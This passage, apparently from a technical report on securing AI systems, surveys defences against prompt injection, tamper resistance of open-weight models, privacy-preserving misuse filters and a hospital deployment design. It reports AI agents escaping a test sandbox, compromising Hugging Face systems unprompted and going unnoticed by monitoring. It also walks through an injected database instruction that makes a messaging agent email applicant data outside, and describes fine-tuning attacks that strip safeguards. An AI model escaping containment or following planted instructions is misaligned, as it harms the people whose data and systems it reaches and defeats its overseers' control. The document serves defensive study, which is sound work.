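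| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

The experiments used no security policies, so the losses come from the fixed programs and, for multi-CaMeL, from its limits on what agents can tell each other. Policies like those protecting Ana's contract could block more tasks. Fable 5's figures include harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

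Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant that finds that a meeting was cancelled can look up the reason, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. In other cases, an agent returned data for the wrong dates and the program continued.

Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the performance loss to shrink as models improve, but their evidence is mixed. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5 points, but it lowered Fable 5's by 21, more than the 17 points that the much older GPT-4.1 lost.

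GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, but those attacks were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't settle whether a strong model needs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted to their targets had some success against every frontier model tested. Losing 13 points seems acceptable for an assistant that can send contracts, but probably not for one that only summarises public web pages.

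### When one agent instructs another

Putting CaMeL in each agent cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the way agents pass work to one another.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, summarised it, and pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The messaging agent treated everything it received as its user's words, so it sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it moved from one agent to the next.

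Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data. For example, the coordinating agent would write "send the attached text to Julie" and pass the summary as a variable, which the third agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against it. The design covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes instructions from only one other. It would need further work to cover agents that share a memory or send messages freely in both directions.

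### The Hugging Face incident

A model can't get past a firewall by persuasion, but a capable one can search it for flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In a technical report in August 2026, OpenAI said that agents running on these models had escaped and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July, without any human directing them to do so. The agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

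The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could reach supporting services that did, and previously unknown flaws in one of these gave them a way out. The environment's isolation therefore depended on the security of each of these services. CaMeL and FIDES similarly depend on the security of the machine running the interpreter, because an agent that took over that machine could change the labels or call the tools directly.

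The company's monitoring also failed to stop the agents in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

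OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the tests ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that protect its public products. In later experiments, the production software and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. Because this large improvement only reduces how often the model misbehaves, isolation still has to hold when it does.

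OpenAI designed its remedies on the assumption that any one barrier may fail. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. The company is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations, isolating or replacing the supporting services, and preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack these barriers continuously, because routine system changes can open new gaps between tests.

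## Can a developer keep control of a model after releasing its weights?

A developer that publishes its weights keeps very little control over them. It can make some abilities harder to restore by keeping the relevant material out of the training data. But researchers estimated that restoring such abilities in two families of test models would cost under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable data. A lock on the weights works only as long as users can't get the key.

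Every limit in the previous section depends on the attacker not controlling the software that enforces it, but someone who downloads the weights controls all of that software. A guardrail classifier is a separate program, so the holder can leave it out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that rules about who may use a model can't apply once anybody can get the file. The model's refusal behavior is stored in the weights, but the holder can change the weights by fine-tuning. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

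Some people who download a model weaken its safeguards by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its own discharge letters could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

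Fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology that served as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. They searched every training document for words on a blocklist. If a document contained at least two, they used a small classifier to determine whether to remove it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

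Models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion word-pieces of filtered text, did about as well on tests of general ability as a model trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million word-pieces of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

Those 305 million word-pieces are only about 0.06% of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50. The defence therefore depends on how hard the data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data sets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and that genuinely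 dangerous material may take more expertise to collect. This is a real obstacle for one person working alone, but only one attacker has to overcome it, because that person can then publish the retrained model.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on chosen subjects, helped against this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

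### Does ignorance slow down relearning?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing knowledge explains the resistance to tampering. Many different sets of weights can describe exactly the same model, and some learn faster than others, so a model's lack of knowledge does not determine how quickly it can be trained to acquire it.

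Researchers converted the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model to an equivalent set of weights, at almost no cost, and fine-tuned it on test questions. It scored 69.3% on those questions, compared with 58.5% without the conversion and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect", but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They ran each test three times, for only 293 updates, and on new questions the converted model still scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. The result does show that slow recovery in one test doesn't guarantee it in another.

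Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Scaling to the largest size improved predictions about viral mutations only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, while predictions about other proteins improved almost equally in both. Fine-tuning undid the effect of this filtering too. Restoring the lost performance cost no more than about $80 in GPU time, even for the largest model.

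Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, strengthened filtering by making a model actively worse at the unwanted subject during training. Ordinary training moves the weights θ in small steps that reduce the prediction error L. Every 50 steps, their software took one step in the opposite direction on some of the documents that the filter had removed. In simplified form, the two steps are

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) and θ ← θ + cη∇M(θ),

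where M is the error on the removed documents, η the size of an ordinary step, and c, set to 3 or 5, the strength of the suppression.

The experiments used medicine as the unwanted subject. For the largest model, with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring its predictions back to the unfiltered model's level, against 0.10 million with filtering alone. The larger amount is still only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The advantage over filtering alone was twentyfold for this model but threefold for the smallest. General ability declined little, though ability in biology, a closely related subject, declined more.

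The 0.10 million word-pieces here and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* are hard to compare, mostly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well larger ones answered difficult questions. Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring an ability took a larger share of the original training in larger models, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights, found that it took a smaller share. Neither result is strong evidence about frontier models.

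### Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

Training a new model is expensive, so developers would prefer to add protection to one they already have. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on an unwanted subject towards a random direction. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to their largest filtered model and found that an attacker then needed only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as before. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, another protection added after training.

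A more ambitious approach rehearses the attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method known as TAR. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, the developer in outline looks for weights θ that keep

S(A(θ)) + G(θ)

small, where S measures unsafe behaviour after the attack and G measures errors on ordinary tasks. The paper describes TAR as the first method to hold up under the attacks its authors considered.

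TAR gave little protection when others tested it. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, including one protected with TAR, and tried 40 settings for each attack. They counted only attacks that kept at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model's worst result exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests. TAR lowered the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues themselves applied TAR to three models, it helped slightly with one and had no effect on the other two.

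Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. This gap is a reason to discount the results for suppression during training, which so far come only from the method's inventors.

These defences worked better against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. One of them, after careful tuning, cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. They may therefore be more useful against careless fine-tuning than against a determined attacker.

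### Where can the key be?

A developer could publish weights that don't work without a key. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts every weight with a secret key and reports that fine-tuning the encrypted weights doesn't restore the model. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so customers who run it on their own computers can save the decrypted weights. Those weights, and any copies the customers pass on, work without the key.

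A customer can still leak the key when it is part of the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents AdaLoc, which withholds a small set of influential weights and uses them as the key. Later updates change only those weights, so the developer doesn't have to lock the model again. If the key were 1% of a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, it would take up 1.4 gigabytes, small enough for a single customer to post online.

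In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to perform well only on input from approved users. They tested this lock on small image collections. The lock is learned behaviour, much like a refusal, so someone who holds the weights can try to train it away.

The secret therefore has to stay somewhere the holder can't read it. One option is to keep it inside a chip. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) proposes hardware that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so that only one chip can decrypt a given copy of the weights. The Weight Custody Manifest, described earlier, similarly releases a key only to approved machines. Both fail if somebody reads the decrypted weights out of the hardware, and physical attacks have already broken some confidential-computing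 chips. The other option is a server that keeps some of the weights and does part of every calculation. The developer can then refuse a request or cut off a customer, but the customer depends on the developer again and loses much of the benefit of an open model.

### Locking one ability and publishing the rest

Medicine shows why a developer might want to lock only part of a model. An ability that one user could misuse may be exactly what a hospital needs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put such abilities in removable modules. Each layer of their model calculates

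h' = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h),

where E₁ is the shared part, each other E is a module for one subject, and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if not. During training, a virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can later delete the module, or publish the shared part and keep the module on a server for approved virologists.

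One training run can therefore produce many versions of a model. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. With a module removed, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, and a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also matched strict filtering. However, Roland and colleagues tested only an attacker who fine-tuned on about half a million word-pieces, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the removed ability.

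| Method | Largest model tested | Attacker's budget | What survived | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | 305 million word-pieces | Strong resistance up to this budget, though Rosati and colleagues dispute the cause | None observed |
| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million word-pieces | Medical prediction fully restored at this point | Little, but more in biology |
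| TAR (tested by Hossain and colleagues) | 8 billion | Nine attacks, 40 settings each | Worst harm score of 0.76, against 0.88 unprotected | MMLU-Pro down from 45% to 18% |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | 0.5 million word-pieces | About as much as with filtering | Little |

### Licences that a chip enforces

If a chip holds the key, it can also enforce conditions. The developer could sign a licence naming the model, the chip and an expiry date, and the chip would not decrypt the weights after that date. This requires a clock that the owner can't turn back. The chip could get the time from the developer's server, sending a fresh random number with each request so that old replies can't be reused, as in attestation. But then a hospital that lost its internet connection might be unable to run its model. The licence also can't restrict weights that are already public,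 because any chip without the restriction can run them.

A licence could also depend on location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. However, an owner who has extracted the chip's signing key can answer from a different machine.

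In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported AI chips are, but would not regulate which models they run. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not force manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with minimal changes, to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

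Supporters want to stop chips from being smuggled to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department had just charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since announced it will require some foreign cloud companies to use NVIDIA's chip-tracking software, which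 makes it hard to defend the claim that the requirements are infeasible.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version gave the department a year to act and accepted "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips around. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection about inspections is sound, and unannounced visits would solve the problem.

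Tracking chips would do little to protect the safeguards in a published model, though it might keep large numbers of chips away from a country that wants to train its own frontier model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run like the one in *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a single GPU. An attacker could rent that GPU in a country where the chip is legal.

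## What happens when these measures are combined?

Some of these measures interfere with each other. The main conflict is between privacy and monitoring, because a provider cannot search its customers' prompts for misuse if it cannot read them. Converting a model to another number format also invalidates the developer's signature, and keeping the weights secret limits what an outside auditor can check. The hospital can still combine the measures sensibly, but no combination of them will correct bad medical advice.

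### Private prompts and misuse monitoring

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. A criminal could ask how a hospital's remote login works one day and request a script that tries many passwords the next, and each request might look like ordinary IT work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also mentions people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or coordinate across accounts. Software that looks for such patterns needs a record of earlier requests. But *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends stateless inference for AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps, which means the service should use a message only to produce the answer and keep no record of it.

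Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares how the two companies handled customer data in August. Business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores past prompts and answers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated software searches them and sends OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share details to appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review.

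The software still has to read the prompts, so the customer has to trust the place where it runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim until the company published the technical details. On 25 November, OpenAI announced a small test of Private Inference, which runs the model itself under confidential computing. The company had not disclosed how Private Inference works, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

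Anthropic has opened a beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer. If only the customer receives the alerts, they help against a dishonest employee but not against a dishonest customer.

### A filter that runs on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate on data it can't decrypt, hides prompts from the provider's filters too. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, run the filter under encryption as well. The server calculates an encrypted safety score p and compares it with a threshold δ:

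g = (1 + sgn(p − δ)) / 2,

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The gate g is therefore 1 for an acceptable prompt and 0 for a harmful one. The server returns

Z = gY + (1 − g)R,

where Y is the model's answer and R a prepared refusal. It does this multiplication without knowing whether g is 0 or 1. The user decrypts Z and finds one or the other.

Encrypted arithmetic is approximate, so g might be 0.01 instead of 0. With a vocabulary of four words, if the hidden answer is the first word and the refusal is the fourth, the user would decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) and could read the hidden answer from the 0.01. The server therefore adds random noise to refusals. The user might then see (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), where the refusal still has the largest value but the noise masks the 0.01. The server draws new noise each time, so someone who triggered the same hidden answer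 a few thousand times by repeating a prompt could average out noise of this size, but that would take an enormous amount of encrypted computation.

Min and colleagues tested three existing filters on a model with 8 billion weights, using 2,215 attacks from six families. Llama Guard is a separate model that reads the prompt, JBShield compares the main model's internal state with states typical of attacks, and GradSafe measures how training on a compliant reply would change the main model's weights. The table gives averages over the six attack families.

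| Filter | Attacks that passed the filter | Attacks that got a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% | 140 GiB, or none if it shares the model's ciphertexts and the server handles half as many requests |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% | 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% | 110 GiB |

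The encrypted filters made the same decision as the ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases, so the weak results come from the filters, not the encryption. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks, but the model would have refused all of those anyway. Attacks spread over several turns of a conversation passed all three filters at least 98.5% of the time.

The filters added no delay because they ran on a second GPU and finished while the first was still generating its 200-token answer. This is easy to achieve when encrypted generation is so slow.

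The design's main weakness is that only the user learns the verdict. The provider can block a prompt but can't count an account's refusals or suspend the account over them, because it can't decrypt g without the user's key and a dishonest user would not report g truthfully. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, an attacker who kept rewording a request would have a 77% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

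### A filter that users can verify

Inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a filter can read the decrypted prompt and pass on only its verdict. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a developer advertises a filter but doesn't run it. The TEE measures a program containing a public filter, then loads the developer's private agent into that program. For each response, the hardware signs a report covering the program's measurement and a hash of the prompt and response. In every trial, changing a line of the filter, a byte of the report or the response made verification fail.

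Writing a response took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and signing the report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18 times as much, but still only $0.19 an hour. The prototype sent its prompts to an outside model, so it did not keep them private. To keep them private, the hospital would also need to run the model in a TEE.

Jin and colleagues warn that a proof of this kind does not prove safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false. Since the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it.

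The approved program controls who receives the filter's verdict, so the hospital should find out exactly what the program reports. A developer that could quietly change the filter could make a "misuse" alert fire whenever a record mentions HIV. The measurement should therefore cover the filter's weights and rules as well as its code. Limiting alerts to a short, fixed list of types also leaves too little room in them to copy out a record.

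### A filter on the user's own device

The third option is to run a filter on the user's computer that checks the prompt before it is sent. This can't protect a provider from dishonest customers, because they can remove the filter. It works better for the hospital, which manages its doctors' computers and can stop them from sending a record to an unapproved service.

Software on the device can also delete names before sending a prompt. Ganesh and colleagues point to studies in which attackers worked out the deleted details from the remaining text. A rare disease and a home town may be enough to identify a patient, but deleting the disease would leave a summary of little use.

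Running the whole model on the device avoids sending anything, but prompts can still leak. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes recovering prompts from a computer's memory after the model had finished, and reports that some popular programs also save prompts unencrypted.

| | Encrypted filter | Attested filter in a TEE | Filter on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompt | The user | The user and the protected program, plus anyone who breaks the TEE | The user and anyone with access to the device, plus the provider if the prompt goes to its server |
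| Who learns the verdict | The user | Whoever the approved program tells | The user and whoever manages the device |
| Can the provider suspend a repeat offender? | No | Yes, if the program reports to it | No |
| Added time | None with a second GPU, but the encrypted model may need hours | 25–38% in Jin and colleagues' test | Depends on the device |

The attested filter is the best choice for the hospital in 2026 because it runs at a usable speed and is the only one of the three that lets the developer act on misuse without reading records. But it depends on hardware that a technician with an interposer can defeat.

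### When the signed model has to change

A host may convert a model's weights to a smaller number format to save memory. The developer's signature then no longer matches, and the check can't distinguish the conversion from tampering.

Other protections change the model's calculations even if they leave its weights unchanged. Min and colleagues replaced one of their model's functions with a polynomial of degree 127 so that the model could run under encryption. Under encryption, 0.3% of filter decisions changed, which would be about 30 a day in a service with 10,000 daily requests. Zero-knowledge proofs also change the calculations because they require whole numbers.

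The developer can avoid a broken chain by converting the model inside a TEE, which can sign a PAL\*M report linking the old file to the new one. The developer should convert the model first, then test its safety, then sign the result, because a test run before the conversion covers a model that the hospital will never use.

### Secret weights and outside auditors

A theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that an auditor who can only send prompts can't rule out a hidden backdoor. One remedy is to have auditors work on site at the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring this way. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.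 Such assessors can follow up a suspicious result, but everyone else has to trust what they report.

Jin and colleagues describe an alternative called attestable audits. The tests run inside a TEE, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights and the developer doesn't need to see the questions. A user can later confirm that the model they are using is one that passed. However, a fixed list of questions finds only the faults that its writers thought to test for. Ideally, the hospital would have both an on-site assessment and a signed hash showing that the assessed model is the one processing its records.

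### The hospital's design

The hospital should start with the measures that still work when the others fail.

1. It limits what the assistant can do. The assistant may read one patient's record, write a summary and propose drug orders, but it has no email or web access. This costs no computing time and limits the damage from every later failure.
2. Doctors log in with passkeys, and ordinary software decides which records each of them may open. Without this, the encryption would protect a thief's session just as well as a doctor's.
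3. The model runs in a TEE, because a summary made under homomorphic encryption would take hours. The hospital accepts only listed processors with current firmware, and checks the server's identity as well as its attestation report.
4. The hospital accepts only the converted model that the developer tested and signed, so that the host can't substitute a cheaper one.
5. The developer's misuse filter runs in the same TEE and tells the developer only the type and severity of an alert. The full alert goes to the hospital, which knows that a question about lethal doses came from its poisons unit.
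6. Only a model without tools reads letters from outside, and the software labels its output as untrusted. A hidden instruction then has no tool to use.
7. Pharmacy software checks each proposed order for dose, allergies and known interactions. A doctor then approves the order itself by using her passkey again. This limits the harm from a faulty model or a stolen session.

The third and fourth measures make security updates harder. An update changes the software's measurement, so a hospital that approves only one version must either approve the new one quickly or keep running the flawed one. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these designs.

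| What goes wrong | What the design prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The host is dishonest | Reading records with ordinary administrator software; swapping the model unnoticed | Tapping a listed machine's memory; seeing the size and timing of requests; switching the service off |
| A thief gets into a doctor's account | Opening records she has no access to; approving orders without her passkey | Reading her patients' records until the session ends |
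| A referral letter contains hidden instructions | Sending data out; ordering drugs without approval | Distorting the summary, for example by leaving out an allergy |
| The model is faulty | Orders that break a written rule | Wrong advice that no rule covers |

The host is the most worrying of these because several protections depend on the same chip. If the host extracts the chip's signing key, it can forge the evidence that the TEE is sound, that the filter ran and that the right model answered, so using all three checks is not much safer than using one.

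### A wrong answer that passes every cryptographic check

Suppose a patient takes methotrexate for arthritis, and a referral letter adds trimethoprim for an infection. Together, these drugs can dangerously suppress the bone marrow. The model lists both correctly but writes that there are no important interactions.

The doctor's passkey is valid, the attestation report comes from a genuine chip with approved software, and the model's hash matches the signed one. The misuse filter finds nothing harmful. A zero-knowledge proof would also succeed, because the model does produce this summary from this record. Allen and colleagues distinguish three things a user may doubt: whether the program reflects what the user intended, whether it ran on the right input, and whether the output came from that program and input. The cryptographic checks do not address the first doubt.

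If the model misses a dangerous drug interaction, the pharmacy's interaction database should catch it, because the database doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If the model misses 2% of dangerous interactions and the database misses 5%, only 0.1% will get past both, provided their errors are independent. But both read the same medication list. If 1% of lists leave out one of the drugs, perhaps because a specialist elsewhere prescribed it, about 1.1% will get past both. A pharmacist who asks the patient what she is taking could catch some of those.
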